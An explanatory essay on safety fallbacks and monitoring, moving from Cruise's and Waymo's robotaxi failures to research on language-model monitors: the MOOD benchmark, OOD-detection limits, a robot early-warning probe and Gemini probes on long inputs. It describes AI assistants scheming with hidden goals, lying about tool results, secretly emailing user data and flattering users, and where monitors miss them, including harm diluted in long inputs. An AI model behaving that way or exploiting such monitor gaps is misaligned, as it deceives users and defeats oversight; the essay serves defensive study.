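When Michigan's sepsis alerts became unmanageable, the hospital could switch them off because nurses and doctors were still watching the patients. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its designers have to choose in advance what it does when it can't continue safely. Usually it stops or pulls over. The industry standard SAE J3016 calls the result a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces crash risk when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Stopping has the same role here as the backup controller in runtime assurance.

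Stopping in the lane is simplest because it needs little more than working brakes, but it leaves an obstacle in the road. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move again, perhaps while it still can't reliably identify what is around it.

The standard doesn't say how safe the stopped condition has to be. Law scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has spent four years pushing for a minimum requirement. On the standard's scale, a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver wouldn't pause, arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4.

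### The Cruise collision of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

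Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and Cruise published the findings in January 2024. The car's software had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic. That response is sensible after another vehicle has clipped the car's side but dangerous with a person underneath. A camera on the left of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

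The trigger had fired promptly and the car had carried out the chosen manoeuvre. The manoeuvre was simply the wrong one for that collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update to keep them stationary after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the update, such a collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road tests would probably miss an event that rare, but a large fleet would eventually encounter it. Waymo, a rival company, has now driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, enough for one to ten such collisions at Cruise's estimated rate.

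General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024. A year later, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in the same city of staying still when they should have moved.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The utility, PG&E, said the major outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later at around 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

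Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In some cases, though, the software first asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that these staff send advice while the car's own software does the driving.

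In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, Waymo (2026) says the first few hours went well and the trouble began at about 5 pm. Confirmation requests then rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions in traffic that was already bad. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and began clearing its cars from the streets. But Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, told a hearing in March that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reports.

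Waymo's executives attribute the surge to the scale of the blackout and to the software's caution at dark traffic signals. Nightfall may also have contributed, since the sun set shortly before 5 pm, but the company's filing doesn't mention it.

In the affected area, 829 Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer between noon and 11 pm, an average of about two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the remaining 4%. It also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

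The total also overstates the trouble at dark signals, because it includes stops in ordinary congestion or behind other vehicles. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than 23 stops for every 100 successful crossings, so the cars usually handled a dark signal without a long wait.

According to SFCTA, the exceptions included at least three Waymo cars that hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation of city records, adds that six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocked a road at Alamo Square.

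### How a backlog grows

A surge of requests can quickly overwhelm the remote staff who answer them. Suppose the cars send 60 requests a minute and the staff can answer 40. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after an hour 1,200 requests are waiting. The next car to join the queue will wait 30 minutes while the staff answer those.

In general, if *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *c*, with *a* greater than *c*, then after *t* minutes

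backlog = (a − c) × t, and delay = (a − c) × t / c.

This delay grows even if all the staff work at full speed and make no mistakes, though alarm fatigue would make it worse. It also continues after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another hour to clear it.

The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a real fleet has a limited number of cars, and a car that is already waiting doesn't usually send new requests. Suppose instead that 800 cars each need an answer after every ten minutes of driving, and the staff can still answer 40 requests a minute. At first the cars send 80 requests a minute. As more cars stop, fewer are left to send requests, until 400 are driving and 400 are waiting, each for about ten minutes, and this continues for as long as the blackout lasts.

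If each car needed an answer only every 20 minutes, the 800 cars would send 40 requests a minute and the staff could just about keep up. Halving the number of requests would remove most of the waiting. Doubling the staff would work equally well but is much harder during a blackout.

Both examples leave out the effect of the stopped cars on traffic, which could prompt further requests from other cars. The order in which staff answer requests also matters, because helping the second car in a line does no good while the first is still waiting. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures from that Saturday were blocking others. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which he has seen elsewhere in the industry, can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

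The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the company had more than 2,500 cars across all its cities at the time. That is at least 36 cars per assistant, even if all 70 were on duty at once. Waymo declined to tell the city the actual ratio.

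A ratio like that can work well on an ordinary day, when one car needs help with roadworks and another, half an hour later, with a badly parked lorry. The requests have unrelated causes, so the company can staff for average demand. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, but of the cars' ability to drive without remote help rather than of a set of supposedly separate safeguards.

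Some experts first suspected instead that the cars may have lost all contact with the remote staff, because the blackout had also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo later said that requests arrived but replies were late, which makes a general loss of contact less likely. But the company is the only source for that account, and it doesn't rule out poor connections in some places.

### Safe for one car, unsafe for a fleet

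When a single robotaxi reaches a junction and its software has low confidence, waiting with its hazard lights on may well be safer than crossing. The stopped car is a nuisance, but other drivers can usually go around it, and a remote assistant will normally respond soon.

Whether stopping is safe depends on a car's surroundings, and on 20 December many Waymo cars stopped near each other. They took up the lanes that drivers needed to get around each other. They also needed help from the same remote staff, and city dispatchers who tried to report a stopped car had to wait on the same hotline. The danger from each stop therefore grew with the number of stops. Repeated safety tests of one car at one dark junction would not have found this problem.

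The three cars known to have hindered emergency services amount to about one for every 500 recorded stops. That risk is much harder to accept for a company whose cars can make 1,600 long stops in an afternoon and evening than it might be for one car that rarely stops.

A safe state for a fleet would have to limit how many cars can stand in traffic lanes, for how long, and how close to a fire station or hospital. When Waymo suspended its service, it told its cars to pull over and park so that they could return to depots in waves. This was closer to a safe state for the fleet, but the depots depended on the same grid. Waymo had already started calling some cars back at about 3 pm because its facilities were losing power.

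Accounts also differ on why Waymo took its cars off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, and that the company had agreed. Waymo cites the traffic conditions and the city's advice to stay home. The hearing also revealed that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. If Waymo was waiting for the lights to come back on, it was relying on a guess about how long the disturbance would last, as Japan's blackout rules had done before Fukushima.

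Waymo's practice of letting passengers finish their trips gave it another reason to delay, and it did not cancel rides already in progress. This was reasonable for each passenger, but it kept more cars on the road while the queue was growing.

### Was it foreseeable?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". He told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* (Mexico Business News) reports that he thought too many cars had needed help at once. He is most worried about earthquakes, and wants regulators to demand proof that the companies can handle one. He also suggested disaster drills with city officials at Waymo's test sites.

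Waymo replied that the "sheer scale" of the outage had kept its cars stopped longer than usual while they confirmed the state of the junctions. It said most passengers had completed their trips and that it was already learning from the event. In a filing a month later, Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge".

Koopman's argument is stronger. California often loses power, as the robotics researcher Missy Cummings pointed out, and Waymo had programmed its cars to handle dark traffic signals. The company acknowledges that it introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. By December 2025 the fleet was much larger, but Waymo had not adapted the checks to its size. The blackout was novel only in its size, and anyone who knew how many cars and remote staff there were could have estimated when the queue would start to grow.

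I would not blame operations alone. Better staffing would have shortened the waits, but the cars would still have waited in traffic, because the software's designers decided that a car should wait in the junction when its software was uncertain. Smith's question about level 3 and level 4 concerns this choice of minimal risk condition.

### Waymo's changes

Waymo described two changes in its filing. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, went further at the hearing, saying that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December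 power outage*).

The alert monitors the whole fleet, which no single car's software could do. If 20 cars in one district each send one request, each request looks normal on its own, but the total is a clear sign of a blackout.

The second change deals with the cause of the queue, and the invented example suggests that it could work very well. But the cars will now cross junctions without the confirmation check, which was there to stop them from entering at the wrong moment. The loss of protection depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car to wait, and Waymo's public accounts don't include that number. The instruction also has to reach the cars, so a disaster that cuts off mobile networks could block both the instruction and the remote help.

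Waymo told the city that it had also introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first and given its hotline staff more training. Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at the company, admitted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that "we did not perform well" on the day. He said there would now be an open line of communication during large events. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said a new state law requires an answer within 30 seconds.

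### What the regulators decided

The CPUC and the DMV both looked into the blackout. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but claimed the number of stops was confidential. Waymo released the number three weeks later and told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the CPUC's new rules to address.

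In August, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December blackout. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) dismisses the objection as outside the staff's authority, because the DMV is responsible for deciding whether the cars can drive safely on public roads. But the DMV had approved the same expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout.

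The CPUC staff asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and procedures in writing. That description is weak evidence that the procedures will work when hundreds of cars need help at once. Neither approval shows that anyone outside the company has tested the repair.

### Other disruptions in 2026

No blackout on a similar scale appears to have tested the new software as of late November 2026, but other disturbances exposed different limits in Waymo's fleet.

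*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some Waymo cars ran out of charge in gridlock that evening and blocked traffic. Nearly 100,000 people had come to watch the fireworks at the Golden Gate, and Waymo had reduced its service near the waterfront and sent a representative to the city's emergency centre. Robotaxis regularly drive in heavy traffic, but this congestion lasted longer than some of the cars' remaining charge. A car with no charge can't pull over, so it stops in the road, the worst form of the minimal risk condition, even if its software would have chosen a safer place.

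Lurie thought that was not nearly enough. Lautier reports in *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco* that Lurie asked the state to require robotaxi companies to move stuck cars out of traffic immediately, change routes and service areas in real time, share data on stopped cars with local agencies, and prove that they can handle large crowds. The first requirement would set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, much as Smith proposes, but Lurie's would apply to the company as well as the car.

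The next failure came on 18 November, when several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Software that helps cars cross dark junctions would not have helped them here.

Four days later, with more rain and very high tides forecast, Lurie announced that Waymo had agreed to pause its San Francisco service starting the next day, before the storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing service based on a forecast means the cars are parked off the road before any get stuck. This is probably the best option available for a storm, although people who depend on the service lose it in bad weather. An earthquake would give no such warning. The cars would already be out, many with passengers,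 and would have to find somewhere to park while the traffic signals were dark and the remote staff were possibly out of reach.

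## Language-model monitors tested on failures absent from their training

Waymo could have rehearsed a citywide blackout because its engineers knew what one was. Developers of language-model monitors also need to know how a monitor handles failures nobody has described yet, and they can't collect examples of those failures for a test.

Testing a monitor on failures absent from its training is harder than testing it on known ones, because outsiders usually can't tell which failures a developer included in the training data. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples of good and bad behaviour and found large differences between them. A high score may mean that a monitor handles new failures well, or only that it was trained on these ones. Even a completely new failure would not stay new for long, because developers would train the next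 generation of models on it.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own monitors on data that deliberately leaves out seven known types of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), includes this restricted training set and tests monitors on the seven omitted types.

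### Seven withheld failures

The training set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers took prompts from a public collection, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model score the harm. They then trained general language models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families on these labels to serve as guard models.

In four of the test sets, the prompts themselves differ from those in training. One consists of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Another contains requests for software, which the assistant answers with insecure code. The other two involve tools, such as a program that sends email. In one, the assistant lies about a tool, for instance by saying it created a playlist when the tool returned an error. In the other, it secretly uses a tool that nobody asked it to use, such as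 by emailing the user's data to a stranger.

The other three sets pair ordinary prompts with unusual answers. In one set, the assistant flatters the user extravagantly. In another, it tries to control the user through subtly harmful advice. In the third, it schemes, and each answer includes private reasoning in which it reveals a hidden goal and plans to avoid detection.

The withheld failures were absent only from the guard models' safety training. The underlying language models were trained on vast amounts of text that probably included insecure code and articles about jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard model learns what counts as unsafe from the later, labelled examples. They also used a language model to search samples of the guard models' training data for the withheld failures. It found matches in 7.8% of the sample for controlling advice,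 2.9% for jailbreaks and at most 1.4% for the other types. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the searching model. However, the guard models caught controlling advice more often than any other withheld failure, so it may have been less new to them than the rest.

### Measuring how strange a conversation is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector responds to unfamiliarity rather than danger, so it might catch a failure that the guard model wrongly classifies as safe. Feng and colleagues tested four types of detector.

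The first uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the standard formula is

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N].

If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. With probabilities of 0.25, it would be 4. The researchers trained the model to predict safe conversations, so a high perplexity means that a conversation's text is unlike theirs.

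Averaging can hide a short anomaly. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and one has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 2.13, compared with 2 if all 100 had a probability of 0.5. Flattery is easier to detect because it affects many words, but a false claim about a tool may depend on one or two.

The second detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, allowing for the group's shape. Here the point is h, a list of numbers from the guard model's last internal layer. The researchers calculated the average μ of these lists over safe training conversations, and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The distance is

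D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

Suppose there are only two numbers, a and b, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²).

With r = 0.9, the two numbers nearly always rise and fall together. A conversation at (2, 2) has a distance of 2.05, while one at (2, −2) has a distance of 8.94, even though both are the same straight-line distance from the centre. Neither 2 nor −2 is unusual by itself, but they hardly ever occur together.

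The third detector is an ensemble of five guard models. It takes the highest of their scores, in the hope that at least one will detect something odd. The fourth is a language model trained to follow instructions, which is given a set of principles and outputs its confidence that the conversation complies with them.

To combine a guard model with a detector, Feng and colleagues add the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score.

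They choose the largest weight λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, so the withheld failures don't affect the choice.

### From 39% to 45%

At the thresholds used for the main results, each monitor fires on 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, or about 22. The figures below show recall for guard models based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The averages over the seven withheld types are calculated from the other rows.

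| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
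| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's headline result is that adding both detectors raises recall from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar kinds of harm, on which every version scores about 91%. For the withheld failures alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The gain is slightly larger than the headline suggests, but the level is lower. (The combined figure also varies within the paper, from 45.7% in the main results to 44.8% in an appendix.)

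The guard model caught 91% of dangerous conversations involving familiar harm but only 31% of those involving unfamiliar harm, and this fall matters more than the gain from the detectors. A developer who tested the model only on the kinds of harm it was trained on would think it missed one dangerous conversation in 11, when it missed more than two in three involving the types withheld from training.

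The detectors help considerably with jailbreaks and scheming but hardly help with lies about tools or insecure code, a difference the average doesn't show. With both detectors, the monitor flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations but only 0.7% of the lies and 0.6% of the insecure code, so it catches fewer of these failures than flagging 1% of conversations at random would.

The guard model alone misses 63% of the scheming conversations, which is surprising because the assistant reveals its hidden goal in the text that the guard model reads. The jailbreak figures may understate how well the monitors perform, because both jailbreak examples printed in the paper end in a harmless answer. In one, the user asks in code how to sabotage an airliner's navigation, and the assistant only describes how navigation systems work. The benchmark counts a monitor that lets this conversation through as having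 missed a failure.

The other two detectors did less well. The five guard models in the ensemble made nearly the same judgements, so their average recall over all eight sets was 37.1%, lower than a single guard model's. Adding the instruction-trained model's uncertainty to the guard score raised the average from 38.8% to 41.2%. The instruction-trained model averaged only 18.2% when used alone to judge whether conversations complied with the principles. It occasionally gave safe conversations very bad scores, so the researchers had to set an extreme threshold. Yet it caught 14.7% of secret tool use, more than any other method.

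The detectors also help less when fewer false alarms are allowed. At a false alarm rate of 2%, adding both raises the eight-set average from 44.1% to 50.2%, but at 0.5% the average rises only from 33.7% to 35.5%. A large service would need an even lower rate. In the earlier example of a million sessions with ten dangerous ones, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms. If the ten dangerous sessions were spread evenly over the withheld types, the guard model would catch about three, and adding the detectors would catch one more.

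### Larger models and broader training

Larger guard models generally did better. In the Qwen2.5 family, average recall over all eight sets was 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% with 7 billion and 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest model raised average recall to 36.7%, so Feng and colleagues conclude that OOD detection can help more than making the guard model 20 times larger.

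The Gemma results don't support such a strong conclusion. The smallest model reached 34.8% with both detectors, while a guard model four and a half times its size reached 38.8% with neither. With both detectors, the 27-billion-parameter model also had a lower average (40.8%) than the 9-billion-parameter model (45.7%). The researchers suspect that their training settings, which were the same for every size, didn't suit the largest model. Neither family detected much insecure code. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard model caught none of it alone and 0.5% with both detectors.

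A developer could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope that it learns what they have in common. To test this, the researchers trained guard models on six of the seven withheld types and tested each on the one left out. For Gemma 2 9B, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on secret tool use, but only from 0.0% to 1.9% on insecure code. Recall averaged 51.8% over the seven types, compared with 39.2% for the detectors.

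Part of this gain arises because the test sets resemble each other. Training on lies about tools, for example, helps a guard model recognise secret tool use. To separate that effect from the benefit of variety, the researchers trained six guard models on one extra type each and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. On most types, the single guard model with varied training did about as well as the six together, so the researchers warn against relying on variety alone.

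That comparison favours the six, however, because each has its own false alarm rate of 1%. Together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model flags 1%, so variety may help more than the researchers conclude. Developers should probably use both an OOD detector and broader training, since the detector is easy to add and broader training seems to catch more.

### Harmless but strange, harmful but ordinary

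An OOD detector can only detect that a conversation is unlike the training data, so it can flag safe ones. Feng and colleagues tested how often this happens by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which the training data lacked. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%.

The same combination flagged only 8.5% of the conversations in which the assistant secretly used a tool, such as by emailing a user's private data to a stranger, and 1.8% of the insecure code. Yet it nearly always flagged harmless jokes in Swahili.

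Insecure code can look ordinary. In one example from the benchmark, the assistant completes a web program that deletes a car repair record from a database. The code inserts the visitor's input directly into the database command, so a malicious visitor could enter text that deletes every record. Many harmless programs contain nearly the same lines but include the one precaution that this program lacks.

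The difference may not show up in the guard model's internal numbers either. When Feng and colleagues plotted these numbers for the largest Qwen model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. The Mahalanobis distance helped most with test sets that lay far from this line. Training a guard model to separate safe from unsafe does little to make it represent other differences, much as the image classifier described earlier represented dogs like cats.

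Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut its false alarm rate on the other Swahili conversations from 98.4% to 7.6%, and recall on the withheld failures stayed about the same. But someone first had to read those 20 conversations and confirm they were safe. The benchmark also has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to test whether the change made the detector less likely to flag those too.

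*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues, as Ferreira and colleagues do, that a monitor should detect errors rather than novel inputs. MOOD largely follows this principle, because it measures recall on harmful conversations and reports results for unusual but harmless ones separately.

### Why no detector can recognise everything unfamiliar

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that better detectors can't remove this difficulty altogether. In their setting, an algorithm receives any number of familiar examples but no unfamiliar ones. They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the examples accumulate, whatever familiar and unfamiliar data it later encounters. No algorithm achieves this without restrictions on what data may appear.

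One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be identical. Suppose a monitor should accept requests for code that deletes records when they come from a familiar source and reject them when they come from a new one, but both sources use the same words. If 1 in 1,000 of these requests comes from the new source, the best rule is to accept them all, which is wrong 0.1% of the time. If 900 in 1,000 do, the best rule is to reject them all, which is wrong 10% of the time. The training examples come only from the familiar source and look the same in both cases, so the monitor can't learn from them which rule to use.

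Detection can be impossible even if the two groups never overlap. Suppose the inputs are temperatures, and the training examples include 20.1 and 20.3 degrees but nothing in between. A reading of 20.2 may belong to the familiar group and not have come up yet, or it may be the new danger. More examples make the gaps smaller but don't close them. Fang and colleagues proved that a large class of models can't overcome this problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that the problem remains even when any model and any number of examples are allowed.

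Detection becomes possible if there is always a minimum distance between unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones. For example, if that distance is half a degree, every reading within half a degree of a training example must be familiar. With enough examples, these ranges cover nearly all familiar readings, and the detector can reject everything else. Fang and colleagues think such a gap is realistic for pictures that differ clearly in both subject and style.

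Conversations offer no such assurance. "I created your playlist" and "I couldn't create your playlist" have nearly the same wording, and whether the first is a lie depends on what the tool returned.

Changing the threshold can't solve the problem either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

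Detectors can still be useful despite the theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that they work reasonably well on many benchmarks, possibly because real data are easier to handle than the worst case. But a detector's record on seven withheld failures can't guarantee its recall on an eighth unless its designers can say how the eighth will differ from safe data.

### Early warnings from a robot

Even if the features a monitor uses separate failures from ordinary operation, the monitor still needs a threshold that people or machines can tolerate, enough warning time, and a useful action to take when it fires.

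In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera pictures and written instructions into robot movements. They ran it in a simulator on five tasks, 20 times each. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with a normal picture, and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the picture (a covariate shift).

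They then fitted an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states, to recognise when a failure was near. In failed runs with the black rectangle, the probe distinguished moments shortly before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A simpler monitor, which checked whether small changes to the picture altered the robot's movements, scored 0.496, no better than chance.

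The high figure comes from an easy test. The researchers fitted and tested the probe on separate runs, but these shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the result may partly reflect the probe's having been fitted to similar situations. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, without refitting the probe, the AUROC fell to 0.689. A third change, to the colours, caused no failures in 100 runs, so it couldn't test the probe.

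The probe also gave too many warnings. The researchers set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with a normal picture, and it averaged 3.32 warnings per run on those same runs. A high AUROC doesn't prevent this, because a warning can start at many points in a run. If 5% of steps exceed the threshold, a 300-step run has about 15 such steps. Some of the warnings may have been right, since the robot often failed even with a normal picture, but an operator who received about three warnings per run would soon have the same problem as Michigan's nurses.

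The warning time is also uncertain. The test counted a moment as "before a failure" if it came within 15 steps of the recorded failure time. Software recorded that time when the robot dropped an object, picked up the wrong one or stopped making progress. If the software detected none of these, it used the end of the run, which may have been long after the robot's last chance to recover. Mahato and Ren say people need to check the recorded times before anyone can establish a useful warning time.

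They also did not test a supervisor or a safe fallback. They tried having the robot repeat its last movement, send a dummy command or abort, but none of these responses identifies what has gone wrong or completes the task. The robot's monitor has no tested recovery comparable to the pull-up that Auto GCAS triggered.

### No test of a lasting disturbance

None of these experiments tests how a monitor performs when a disturbance persists. MOOD scores each conversation once, separately from the others. In the robot study, the altered picture lasts for the whole run, but the researchers never vary how long it lasts, and every run ends in success or failure.

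A recurring failure gives a monitor more chances to catch it. If an assistant secretly used a tool in 100 conversations, and each had an independent 2.2% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 89%. But reviewers would have to recognise that alarm among the false ones, about 100 for every 10,000 safe conversations. The alarms are also unlikely to be independent. If an assistant hides the same email in the same way each time, the conversations will look similar, so a monitor that misses the first will probably miss most of the others.

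## Monitors in very long inputs and long-running tasks

A monitor can miss even a familiar danger if the input is far longer than those its developers tested it on. Google's Gemini 2.5 models accept about a million tokens at once, roughly as much text as eight novels. A programmer may paste in a whole codebase, and an AI agent's record of its own work can grow just as long.

Long inputs and long tasks cause different problems. A long input arrives all at once, so the monitor only has to find a short dangerous passage in a lot of text. During a long task, the monitored model also has time to lose track of an instruction, or to keep trying after a safeguard has stopped it.

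### How an activation probe works

A language model represents each token in a text as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in every layer. The list reflects the token's meaning in context, so "inject" gets different numbers in a text about vaccines than in one about database attacks. An activation probe, the type of small classifier used in the robot study, computes a danger score from these lists.

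Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model already calculates. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service.

The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a token's list by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score s. It then averages the scores of all n tokens:

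score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n.

An attention probe uses a weighted average instead. It learns a second number, a, for how relevant each token is, and the token counts in proportion to eᵃ:

score = (e^a₁ × s₁ + … + e^aₙ × sₙ)/(e^a₁ + … + e^aₙ).

In practice an attention probe calculates several of these averages, called heads, and adds them together.

### Short training, long test

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes work on long inputs. They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look much like the questions that security staff ask every day.

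Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short. The researchers also set the thresholds on short prompts, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. For the long test, they surrounded short coding requests with code from public repositories, producing harmless inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long harmful inputs in a similar way, so the harmful requests were of a familiar kind and only the amount of text around them was new.

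| Monitor | Misses, short harmful | Misses, long harmful | False alarms, short harmless | False alarms, long harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Selected new design | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
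| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a classifier | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

On short inputs, the attention probe did almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that read the same text. On long inputs, the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten harmful requests, and the averaged linear probe missed almost all of them. An operator who watched only the false alarm rate would not notice either failure, because that rate stayed at or near zero.

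### Why averages miss and maximums misfire

Averaging scores across an input can hide a short anomaly, as it does with perplexity, and the problem gets worse as the input gets longer. Suppose a monitor scores each harmless token −1 and each token in a harmful request 2, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0. A harmful request of 100 tokens averages 2 and sets off the alarm. Adding 900,000 tokens of harmless code lowers the average to −0.9997, compared with −1 for the code alone. No threshold could reliably separate the two, because in practice the averages of harmless texts differ from each other by far more than 0.0003.

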